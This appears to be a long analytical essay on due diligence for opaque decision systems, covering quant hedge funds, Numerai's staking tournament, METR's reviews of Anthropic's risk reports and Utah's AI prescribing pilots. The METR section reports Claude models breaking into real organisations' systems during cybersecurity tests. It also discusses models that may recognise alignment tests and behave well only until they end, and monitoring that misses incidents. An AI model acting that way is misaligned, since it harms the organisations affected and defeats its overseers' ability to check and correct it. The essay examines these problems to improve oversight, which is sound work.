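Managers may object that complex code contains many small errors, and that reporting them all would mean sending clients many trivial notices and might reveal something about the model. A threshold in the contract can meet most of these objections. An allocator with $100 million in an account might ask for notice within 30 days of any error that probably cost it more than $100,000. The notice could state when the error began, what it cost and whether the manager had fixed it, without describing the code. Without a deadline, an internal investigation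 can delay disclosure for months, as it did at AXA Rosenberg.

#### Protecting staff who report problems

At both firms, employees knew about the weakness long before clients did. The AXA Rosenberg employee who found the coding error recommended the right response within days, but his colleagues followed Rosenberg's order for months. With an anonymous channel, the chief executive might have learned of the error sooner, though the group was so small that Rosenberg could probably have guessed who had used it.

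Two Sigma's employees raised their concerns internally, but the firm still did not fix the weakness. Staff in that position need to be able to go to a regulator. Two Sigma's separation agreements made this harder by requiring departing employees to state that they had not filed a complaint with any government agency. An employee who had complained would have had to lie or reveal the complaint. The SEC found that the agreements broke its rule protecting whistleblowers. Before investing, an allocator can ask to read a manager's standard separation agreement and have a lawyer check it for such clauses.

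## Numerai and Bridgewater's AIA fund: giving money to machine-learning systems

At AXA Rosenberg and Two Sigma, at least some employees could read the models. Numerai, a San Francisco hedge fund firm that Richard Craib founded in 2015, trades on models that nobody at the firm can read, because outsiders build them and send in only the forecasts. Numerai therefore has the same problem as an investor who cannot inspect a fund's strategy, and it responds by making the outsiders bet on their own forecasts. Bridgewater, a much larger firm, built a machine-learning system in-house and opened a fund that runs mainly on it.

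### How Numerai trades on models it cannot see

Numerai runs a forecasting tournament and gives entrants free data on the world's stocks. Each row describes one stock on one date, with features such as its price relative to earnings, its recent price moves and analysts' ratings. According to Numerai's *Data*, entrants train models to predict how each stock will do over the next 60 business days, excluding any movement it shares with its market, country or industry.

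For years Numerai disguised the data so that entrants could not tell which company a row described. According to Numerai's *FAQ*, this also stopped them from trading on their predictions elsewhere. Numerai's *v6.0 Dataset* (2026), released on 16 October, ended the disguise by including real stock identifiers. It has 1,040 features, and the main tournament switched to it on 6 November. The change makes old data a weaker test, because a language model given the company and the date may have learned in training what the share price did next. Numerai's live scores are still a fair test, because entrants submit the predictions before the outcomes are known.

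Five days a week, entrants submit a number for each stock, predicting how well it will do compared with the others. They keep their code, trained models and any data of their own to themselves, unless they choose to upload a model for Numerai to run.

They can also stake NMR, Numerai's cryptocurrency, on a submission. Numerai's *Staking* sets out the rules. Numerai scores every submission, but a model without a stake has no weight in the combined forecast that the fund uses. Entrants cannot withdraw a stake while its round is running, which takes about twelve weeks. Since 6 November 2026, the result of a round has depended on two scores:

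return on stake = 8 × accuracy + 32 × contribution

Accuracy measures how closely the predictions matched the stocks' later performance. Contribution measures how much the predictions added to the combined forecast, so a model that copies that forecast earns nothing for contribution. Suppose an entrant stakes 10 NMR and scores 0.01 for accuracy and 0.005 for contribution. The return is 0.08 for accuracy plus 0.16 for contribution, or 24%, and the entrant gets back 12.4 NMR. If the scores were −0.02 and −0.01, the return would be −48%, and the entrant would get back 5.2 NMR. Numerai destroys the lost tokens, so it does not profit from an entrant's losses. An entrant can lose the whole stake or gain up to twice its value.

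Numerai also planned to start reducing payouts on 14 November for models whose predictions change too much over time. Such models would presumably make the fund trade more often and pay more in costs. An entrant whose model's predictions changed twice as much as permitted would keep about 54% of a payout.

### How stakes weight the portfolio

Numerai's *Definitions* describes a separate cryptocurrency tournament that weights each model by its share of the total stake. Suppose the stock tournament combines three models in the same way, and each model rates two stocks from 0 to 1.

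| Model | Stake | Weight | Stock A | Stock B | Stake after the round | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | 60% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 30 | 37.5% |
| Second | 30 | 30% | 0.4 | 0.7 | 36 | 45% |
| Third | 10 | 10% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 14 | 17.5% |

Stock A's combined score is 0.67 (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.1), and stock B's is 0.42. The fund would prefer A, although two of the three models rank B higher. The first model then does badly and loses half its stake, while the others gain. If all three make the same predictions with their new stakes, A scores 0.535 and B scores 0.5475, so the fund would now slightly prefer B.

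Numerai's *Getting Started* compares this process to tuning the weights of a neural network, but the tuning is slow. Numerai calculates that a model that earns 10% in every round and reinvests it grows its stake by about 47% over 260 rounds, or roughly a year. At that rate, it would need about six years to catch up with a model that started with ten times the stake and broke even. The owner could speed this up by buying more tokens, but so can the owner of a failing model, and Numerai's software will automatically top up a reduced stake from the owner's spare tokens. A model's weight therefore depends on its results and on its owner's wealth and confidence.

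### What a stake screens out

Staking discourages careless entrants, since anyone who submits random numbers should expect to gain nothing and may lose money. It also discourages overfitted models, which have learned chance patterns in the old data and fail on new data. Numerai warns beginners that good results on past data are easy to produce and suggests they start with little or no stake.

An entrant could still submit 100 worthless models without staking money on them and then bet on the luckiest, just as a researcher can pick the best of many backtests. But the luck would not carry over to the rounds with money at stake.

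Foster and Young showed that a penalty cannot separate skilled fund managers from fakers who sell disaster insurance. Numerai's entrants have less room to fake skill this way, because they only rate stocks and cannot add options or borrowed money to the portfolio. But the new limits on gains and losses slightly favour risky predictions. Suppose a model without skill is equally likely to return +150% or −150% before the limits apply. The entrant would gain 150% half the time and lose 100% the other half, for an average gain of 25%. Under the earlier limits of 100% each way, the average would have been zero. Returns that large are probably rare.

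The bigger weakness is that the models can all be wrong together. If the three models in the example rely on the same pattern and each loses 30% of its stake, the stakes fall to 42, 21 and 7, but the weights stay at 60%, 30% and 10%. The losses do not shift weight to a better model, because all three did equally badly.

The contribution score pays entrants to differ from the crowd, which should reduce this danger. But models that differ in ordinary months may still fail together when markets change. They may also become more alike as AI agents enter the tournament. *NumerCon 2026*, Numerai's account of its own conference, describes the company as "built for AI agents" and promotes free instruction files that teach agents how experienced entrants work. Hedgeweek's *Numerai AUM surges towards $1bn as AI hedge fund prepares soft-close* reports more than 100,000 sessions on the interface that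 lets outside agents do research and submit predictions. If many of those agents run on the same few language models and follow the same instructions, thousands of entries may contain far fewer independent ideas.

Stakes also do not test what happens after Numerai combines the forecasts. According to Numerai's *Office Hours with Arbitrage*, the combined forecast goes through a large optimisation step that adjusts for factors entrants cannot see. AXA Rosenberg's error was in the link between its risk model and its optimiser. A similar error at Numerai could cost investors money while every entrant's score stayed correct, so Numerai's staff would have to find it.

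### The fund's results

Bloomberg's *Paul Tudor Jones-Backed Quant Manager Returns 20% Using Crowdsourced Ideas* (2023) reported in February 2023 that Numerai's fund had gained 20% in 2022 and that the firm had taken in another $100 million. The fund then lost 17% in 2023. It gained 25% in 2024 and was up about 6% after fees for 2025 when JPMorgan's commitment became public that August, according to Hedgeweek's *Quant hedge fund Numerai secures $500m JPMorgan allocation* (2025). An investor who put in $100 at the start of 2023 had $83 a year later and about $104 at the end of 2024.

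Numerai's announcement made the record look better. It called 2024 the best year in the firm's history and gave the exact return, 25.45%, but it gave no figure for 2023 and mentioned only "challenges" along the way. Numerai also reported a Sharpe ratio of 2.75, calculated with a risk-free rate of zero, which together with the return implies volatility of about 9.3%. Treasury bills paid about 5% in 2024, so the usual formula gives a ratio of about 2.2. That is still excellent, but it covers only one year, which Numerai chose to publicise after it knew the result. The annual returns from 2022 to 2024 average 9.5%, with a standard error of about 13 percentage points, so they are not enough to show that the fund makes money in the long run.

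The system has also changed since it earned that record. On 28 August 2026 Numerai lengthened the main tournament's scoring period from 20 business days to 60. In November it changed the payouts and the data, including which stocks the data cover, and advised entrants to retrain their models. The first round using the new data will finish around the end of January 2027. Until then, the retrained models will have no complete live score, but an entrant who replaces an old model with a new one can still stake the tokens the old one earned.

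### JPMorgan's commitment

In August 2025 JPMorgan Asset Management, one of the largest investors in quantitative funds, committed up to $500 million to Numerai, which managed about $450 million at the time. Numerai said JPMorgan had invested and had "secured $500m in capacity", which means the right to invest up to that amount. It did not say how much JPMorgan had put in.

By 2 December 2026 Numerai managed more than $900 million, up from about $540 million a year earlier, and it planned to close the fund to new investors at $1 billion. JPMorgan may have supplied much of the increase, but other clients and investment gains could also have contributed. Hedgeweek based its report on a company announcement and gave no returns for 2025 or 2026. Numerai tells entrants in its FAQ that it does not disclose the fund's performance, though it did publish the return for its best year.

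JPMorgan probably saw positions, monthly returns and internal controls that the public has not seen, so its decision is some evidence in the fund's favor. But other allocators do not know what it found or what terms it negotiated. A large investor that can withdraw quickly or pays lower fees may reasonably accept a fund that a smaller investor without those terms should refuse.

University endowments have also invested, but in the firm rather than its fund. Numerai (2025) announced in November that endowments had led a $30 million purchase of its shares, which valued the company at $500 million. Shareholders benefit if the firm attracts more money and collects more fees, even in a year when the fund's clients earn little. The purchase is therefore weak evidence that the endowments would trust the fund with their own portfolios.

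### How AI-driven funds have performed

The records of other funds give allocators a better idea of what to expect than Numerai's short one does. *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026), a digest from America's National Bureau of Economic Research, summarises a study by Shuang Chen, Clemens Sialm and David Xu of 7,896 American hedge funds between 2005 and 2024. They counted a fund as AI-driven only if its strategy description named AI techniques for predicting prices and generating trades.

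Before 2017, these funds beat other hedge funds by about half a percentage point a month. After that, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. Early adopters lost their advantage too, which suggests that AI trading as a whole became less profitable and that weaker new firms don't fully explain the decline. We would expect this if more traders were finding the same patterns.

AI-driven funds look better when compared with funds without AI at the same firm, which they beat by about 0.35 percentage points a month. This comparison removes differences in firm quality, although a firm may also assign its best researchers to its AI fund. It is unclear from the digest whether this gap also closed after 2017.

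The study found little sign that AI-driven funds all make the same trades. The average correlation between two of them was 0.021, compared with 0.124 for other funds with the same type of strategy. A portfolio split equally among ten funds, each with volatility of 10%, would have volatility of about 3.4% at the lower correlation and about 4.6% at the higher one. But an average over many years is weak evidence about a crisis, when seemingly unrelated funds can fail together, as in Lo's example.

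### Bridgewater's system

Bridgewater Associates, which Ray Dalio founded, is one of the world's largest hedge fund firms. It mainly makes macro bets, such as on interest rates, currencies and economic growth. Its older funds use computers to make decisions, but people wrote the rules after working out why each one should hold. In July 2024, Bridgewater opened its AIA fund with about $2 billion. The fund mainly uses machine learning to make decisions.

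Most of the AI-driven funds in Chen, Sialm and Xu's study also pursued macro strategies, so AIA resembles them more than Numerai does. Bridgewater can inspect its own code and training data, whereas Numerai can't inspect its entrants' models. But Bridgewater builds the system, tests it and sells the fund itself, and it doesn't have thousands of outsiders betting their own money on the forecasts, as Numerai does. AIA's clients therefore depend more on the firm's internal reviewers.

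Human oversight makes the track record of such a fund harder to interpret. Suppose a fund gains 10%, but the model's own trades would have gained only 4%, and staff earned the rest by overruling it. A client who credits the model with the full 10% will be too confident if the firm later reduces supervision. The firm can prevent this by recording the trades the model proposed each day and showing clients what those trades would have returned alongside the fund's actual results.

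Explanations also need testing. If a system's explanation for buying yen is that American interest rates fell, the firm can run the system again with rates unchanged. If it still buys as many yen, the explanation was probably wrong, even if an economist would have found it persuasive. A client can ask for the results of such tests without seeing the model.

By early December 2026, AIA could have had at most 29 full months of results. Under the formula applied to Renaissance, a record that short is statistically significant only if its Sharpe ratio is at least 1.26. Bridgewater's much longer record comes mostly from rules that people wrote, so AIA's clients face the same difficulty Renaissance's clients had when they judged RIEF partly by Medallion.

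### What allocators ask about AI

Chen, Sialm and Xu found no evidence that funds attracted extra money by disclosing their use of AI unless they also had good returns. Investors do not seem to fall for the AI label alone, but they may only be chasing returns, as they do elsewhere.

Cambridge Associates and Commonwealth Superannuation Corporation mostly ask about the controls around a model, where an allocator can check the answers against records. The questions in AIMA's module for managers who trade by model deal more directly with the model itself.

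Allocators usually ask who can change the model. At Numerai, any entrant can change their own model on any day without telling the firm, so the controls that matter are those on the optimiser and on the rules for stakes and scores. An allocator should ask who approved the changes of August and November 2026, and what tests they ran first. It should also ask what share of the total stake the ten largest entrants hold, and how the portfolio would change without them. Numerai could work out both without seeing anyone's model.

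Investors also need to ask who is accountable, since entrants risk only their tokens and the firm decides how to trade on their forecasts. Someone at Numerai must have the authority to reduce the fund's bets when the combined forecast stops working. Investors can ask who had that authority during the 2023 loss, when they used it and what they changed afterwards. Numerai has said that each of its challenges "made the fund stronger". It could support that claim by running the 2023 forecasts through its current optimiser and showing investors how much the fund would have lost.

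## METR's review of Anthropic's risk report: due diligence on an AI developer

An organisation that gives authority to an AI agent usually knows less about the agent's developer than Numerai's investors can learn about Numerai. Few such organisations can interview the developer's staff or visit its offices, so most rely on what the developer publishes. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a risk report every three to six months. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed parts of these reports, usually with access to material that Anthropic withheld from the public version.

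### What Anthropic claims

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) considers several ways its models could contribute to a catastrophe. One is misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. A misaligned model might, for example, sabotage research inside Anthropic or misuse a customer's systems. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic rated this risk "very low" in February and "low" in August.

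Anthropic supports the rating with eight claims, and an outsider could test most of them.

| Anthropic's claim | A possible test |
|---|---|
| Models probably lack strong abilities to do harm covertly | Give models tasks that require hiding their actions, and count how often they succeed |
| The misalignment Anthropic knows about will probably do little harm | Compare its list of known problems with its incident logs |
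| Severe misalignment that affects a model in most situations, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely | Train a model to have a hidden fault, and see whether Anthropic's usual checks find it |
| Safeguards would probably limit the harm from known misalignment | Plant examples of bad behaviour in the logs, and count how many the monitors catch |
| Anthropic has considered enough of the possible threats | Ask outside experts to look for others |

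The other three claims cover misalignment that appears only in certain situations, the chance of limiting harm if a model is thoroughly misaligned, and the risk that someone deliberately builds a misaligned model.

The third claim in the table is the hardest to establish, because the tests depend on the model not recognising them. Suppose 20 out of 100 models are secretly misaligned. The other 80 all pass an alignment test, and so do five of the misaligned ones. A model that passes then has a 5 in 85 chance of being misaligned, or about 6%. But if the misaligned models recognise the test and behave well until it is over, all 100 pass, and the chance stays at 20%.

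METR (2026) raised this possibility in March as its main disagreement with an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic lists the possibility among the limitations of the August report. It also concedes that its models may be better at covert action than it believes, and that their abilities and inclinations may change suddenly as models grow.

The August report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. Claude may find errors in the reasoning that people can then confirm, but its approval is weak evidence, since the question is whether Claude can be trusted.

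Anthropic also disclosed some of its failures, including a case in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks it disclosed more than it had to. Many of the hedge fund managers in Brown and colleagues' study were less forthcoming. Still, readers of the public report cannot tell what Anthropic left out.

### What METR saw

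METR published its review of the misalignment section on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. It contained examples missing from the public version, but Anthropic had still, in effect, chosen all the evidence.

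Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. It commented on the draft, and in response METR clarified some wording and improved part of its method, but did not change any of its conclusions.

METR (2026) reports that it evaluated another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5.1, in September under an unpaid agreement. Anthropic could edit the summary of that evaluation, and METR then approved the final version.

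Some of METR's earlier reviews drew on more than one document. For the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR staff read internal documents, sent Anthropic written questions and interviewed employees. In the March 2026 review, METR (2026) saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. Questions let a reviewer ask for evidence that the developer did not think to offer or preferred to withhold.

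### METR's verdict

In October, METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. But METR believed this mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing the examples withheld from the public, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

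The reason for the low rating matters as much as the rating, because it affects how long the rating holds. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being misaligned, a misaligned model has a 1% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, and safeguards would fail to stop it half the time. The combined risk is 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.1%. If a more capable model raises the 1% to 20% and nothing else changes, the combined risk becomes 2%. A low rating based on limited capabilities therefore has to be reassessed for each stronger model, whereas good evidence of alignment might stay valid for longer. METR's review came out about three months after the date it covered.

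METR's remark about the withheld examples also helps readers who will never see them. Anthropic may have had good reasons for each redaction, but together the redactions made its monitoring look better in the public report than it did to METR. A deployer reading the report can allow for that.

This was the second time in 2026 that METR agreed with a conclusion but rejected the argument for it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed another part of Anthropic's previous risk report, which argued that the risk of catastrophe from AI automating research was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to provide much evidence about risk, and it noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

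METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report alone. It agreed because of other evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including the results of its own tests. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

### Employee-like access

Five days before the October review appeared, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team much deeper access. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that Anthropic wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. Its solution is to let outsiders see the information and publish their conclusions. Anthropic says these evaluators should own no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally.

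EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received desks, company equipment and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can redact certain kinds of sensitive information, and it decides which material qualifies.

The first results came on 5 November and concerned AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold that Anthropic had set. Such a finding is more useful to an outsider than general criticism because it compares the company with a standard the company chose in advance.

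Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders had to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

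### Compared with an investor's operational review

| | Investor's operational review | METR's October review |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | The investor employs the reviewer or pays a consultant | METR is a nonprofit, but needed Anthropic's cooperation |
| Access | Documents, interviews and usually an office visit | The internal version of one report |
| Third-party records | Administrator, custodian, auditor and prime broker | None |
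| Veto | Some review teams can block the investment | Anthropic could block publication of the review |
| After a bad finding | The investor can decline to invest, or redeem | METR publishes, and Anthropic decides what to change |

The new arrangement improves METR's access and removes Anthropic's veto over findings, but it leaves the other differences largely in place.

An allocator can ask a custodian whether a fund's assets exist, but no outside firm keeps an equivalent record of what an AI model did inside the company that developed it, so even an evaluator working on site is reading the developer's logs on the developer's computers.

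Some of the evidence is independent. METR can run its own tests, and in May those tests helped it reach its view, much as options-market figures had helped Aksia judge Madoff. The UK's AI Security Institute reported an incident from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5, so Anthropic was not the only source for it.

An outside request can also reveal problems before the outsider has examined anything. In July, Anthropic disclosed that it had searched about 141,000 transcripts and found that Claude models had broken into three real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff collecting transcripts for METR in August discovered that the search had missed some, which contained a fourth incident.

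Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This review found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious.

Six evaluators could not repeat that work by hand. At one minute per transcript, one person would need about 77 working years to read all 9.2 million. Reading a random sample would not help much. If METR read 3,000 transcripts and found no incidents, it could be 95% confident only that fewer than one in 1,000 contained an incident, so up to about 9,000 of the full set still could.

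The scan found the four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it works, but a scan that misses one incident in five would still find all four about 41% of the time. An evaluator could learn more by planting several hundred invented incidents and counting how many the scan catches. A similar test with a known answer could have exposed AXA Rosenberg's coding error. Using a reviewing model from another developer would also help, since Claude may overlook the kinds of behaviour it is prone to.

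An allocator who dislikes a reviewer's findings can decline to invest. Neither METR nor a member of the public who reads its review has comparable power. A deployer can use another developer's model or give the agent less authority, but it cannot stop Anthropic from using its most capable models internally, where many of the risks in the report arise.

Anthropic's own commitments do not fill this gap. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a criticism by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, that the latest version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped a promise. The company had promised to slow down or stop if it could not show that risks were under control, regardless of what competitors did. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. He also points to costly safety measures the company has taken, such as delaying a model and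 aggressively filtering biological information.

Developers sometimes act without being forced to. After the recent incidents, Anthropic and OpenAI reported slowing part of their training to improve safety. But an allocator would not give up the right to redeem because a fund had behaved well voluntarily.

### Proposals for regular audits

Several proposals would make outside reviews more regular and easier to compare. Brundage and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, suggest four AI Assurance Levels, ranging from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification designed to withstand deception by the company. Readers could use grades like these to judge how far to rely on a favourable verdict. At present, a deployer could easily give a review of a single document the same weight as a review based on weeks inside the company.

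For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR also assessed misalignment risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same four weeks. In a separate pilot exercise, METR found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

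In September, Amodei called on every frontier developer to admit embedded evaluators. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished models. He compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

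In November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlining legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside laboratories. A developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The government could also block risky training, which METR cannot do when it reports a bad finding. Anthropic has set a target of 15 December 2026 for a separate proposal on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

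### Objections and replies

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and holds no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would disqualify many of METR's people, since an auditor who had lived with or dated someone at the client would normally have to step aside. Amodei's comparison to bank supervisors also makes the present arrangement look stronger than it is, because bank supervisors have legal powers that METR lacks.

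METR's record is consistent with either a captured evaluator or an honest one. In May, October and November, it criticised Anthropic's evidence or judgement but agreed that the risk was low. A captured evaluator might do this to appear tough without causing trouble, and an honest one would do the same if the risk really was low and the reports were poor. Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens will not settle the matter quickly. If the true chance of one were 1% in each reporting period, ten periods would still pass without one about 90% of the time. Evaluators could show sooner that their judgement is reliable by making smaller predictions, such as how many planted incidents a company's monitors will miss.

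Another worry is that large developers will shape legislation to suit themselves. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. Public funding and a regulator that chooses the evaluators would reduce both dangers. But the regulator would still need staff who understand the technology, and many such people have worked at the companies or know people who work there.

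Developers redact evidence for much the same reason that fund managers hide their models, because competitors could copy what they disclose. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that developers should publish the evidence partly so that competitors can copy it. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. She says developers learn about each other's safety methods mainly from public documents, which usually lack the detail needed to reproduce them. Publishing the evidence would also let outside scientists judge an evaluator's work, which would make it harder for a company to hire a friendly evaluator.

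Her argument is strongest for evidence about safeguards. It is weaker for evidence about how AI speeds up research, because publishing it might help a competitor build dangerous models sooner. A developer could reasonably redact a training technique and still publish how often its monitors fail. Where publication is too risky, a second evaluator with the same access could check the first one's judgement.

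Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, says assessing a complete agent remains expensive. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, is in early talks with Anthropic about evaluation work. An agent combines a model with other software, and good software can make a weaker model outperform a stronger one. Testing only the model can therefore give the wrong answer, and a deployer that changes the software may need a new assessment. The expense is easier to justify for developers of the strongest models, because thousands of deployers can rely on the same review, whereas each allocator usually pays for its own.

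Solaiman also says that evaluators' inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare, and that reproducing a test may require access to a model's weights. Cotra doubts that developers' safety claims are precise enough to verify. An accountant can check a balance sheet against accepted rules, but evaluators have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A model may score well on an alignment test only because training taught it to do well on that test.

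Cotra still wants more outside investigations. She thinks that for now they should work more like science than auditing, with investigators proposing ways a company might be wrong about its risks and then looking for evidence. On that view, it was reasonable for an early investigation to end as METR's did in October, with METR accepting a rating but not the argument for it, though that result would be a poor basis for a certificate. Unlike a large accounting firm's name on a fund's accounts, METR's willingness to review Anthropic isn't a sign that the company is honest.

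## Utah's prescribing pilots: authority given to an AI in stages

Utah's government can limit what two companies' AI systems do when they prescribe medicine, a power METR does not have over Anthropic's models. The state has temporarily waived some licensing rules for both companies and gives each company's AI authority in stages, letting it do more without a doctor's approval as its reviewed results accumulate.

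### Two pilots

On 5 October 2026 Nolla Health, a New York company, began a one-year pilot in which its AI issues new prescriptions for acne. Patients pay from $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). An adult fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles, and the AI chooses from a short list of approved treatments applied to the skin. It cannot prescribe pills, and patients with severe acne have to see a doctor.

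ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's account of the stages. Two physicians independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. The AI then issues prescriptions itself until about the 500th patient, and a physician reviews each one afterwards. In the third stage, physicians check only a sample, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a doctor. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight, so the third cannot begin before 28 December 2026.

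Utah's earlier pilot, which became public in January 2026, lets Doctronic's AI renew prescriptions. Patients prove their identity and photograph the label on their medicine. The AI checks a prescription database and asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines. It may not renew controlled substances or change a treatment. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025.

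| | Nolla | Doctronic |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI may prescribe | New topical treatments for acne | Renewals of 192 medicines |
| A physician approves each prescription first | First 100 patients | First 250 patients |
| A physician reviews each prescription afterwards | Up to about the 500th patient | Next 1,000 patients |
| A physician reviews a sample | 10% a month, by the company's account | 5–10% a month |
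| Test for moving on | 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval | A list of measures, with no pass marks |

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes Nolla's final sample as weekly, not monthly.

Few results are public. About three months into Doctronic's pilot, the state had received two monthly reports and knew of no serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. When the AI and a physician disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk to the patient as minor to moderate at worst. Outside testers found ways someone might deliberately misuse the system, but the state thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary patients unlikely. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. Its update omitted the number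 of patients, so readers cannot judge how much the absence of serious incidents means.

### Who answers for a mistake

Utah has agreed not to penalise Doctronic for unlicensed practice while the company keeps to the agreement. It will also not discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on an AI renewal, as long as the doctor does not deal directly with the patient. Patients can still sue the company, which must protect the state's AI office and licensing division from any claims. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids Nolla from making users waive its liability for harm that the AI's prescriptions cause.

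A right to sue is worth little if the company cannot pay. Utah asks applicants to submit their insurance policy, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, but Doctronic's agreement sets no minimum level of cover.

The state can end Doctronic's agreement at any time and for any reason. This is a stronger right than most investors have to redeem, because they may have to wait for a quarterly date and the fund may limit how much they can withdraw at once.

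### The medical board's call for suspension

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter urging the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. They worried that the AI would authorise renewals without the necessary clinical oversight. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) also complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. The state's licensing division, which the board only advises, had approved the waiver.

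The heads of the division and the AI office refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026), they argued that the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care" because a physician still reviewed every renewal. They also said that medical professionals had vetted the plan, and they invited the board to examine the data.

This was a good answer to the call for immediate suspension, but it did not settle whether the AI should later issue renewals before a physician had seen them. The state did respond to the complaint about consultation. Zach Boyd, director of the AI office, told KSL that board members had helped develop Nolla's pilot (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*).

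Other critics object to particular uses or to the standard of proof. Mohamed Jalloh, a pharmacist, told Drug Topics (2026) that it would be unwise to let an AI renew prescriptions, especially for mental health. Doctronic's list includes many antidepressants. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, said Utah had in effect given a medical licence to a non-human. He and other experts want such systems to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors, Sunil (2026) reports in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*.

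Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. Nolla's system might count as a medical device that needs clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration. Utah's agreement does not resolve this question but makes Nolla responsible for obtaining any federal permission it needs.

The state and the companies reply that patients already suffer from slow and expensive care. Margaret Busse, who heads the commerce department, told Fortune (2026) that she hoped the pilot would show where AI can safely cut costs and widen access in low-risk care. Doctronic's proposal points out that doctors often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient. If so, the fair comparison is between the AI and the care patients would otherwise get. But the proposal's benchmarks do not include a comparison group of patients who renew through a doctor,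 and an AI that approved almost everything might score well on the benchmarks for approval rates, speed and patient satisfaction.

Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, says people are right to worry about medical AI that nobody can control, and that Nolla built its programme to be the opposite. The strength of that claim depends largely on how much each stage can establish.

### What a run of clean cases can establish

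Suppose reviewers check *n* prescriptions and find no errors. If the AI's true error rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest error rate that would still produce one at least 5% of the time is the upper limit at 95% confidence:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

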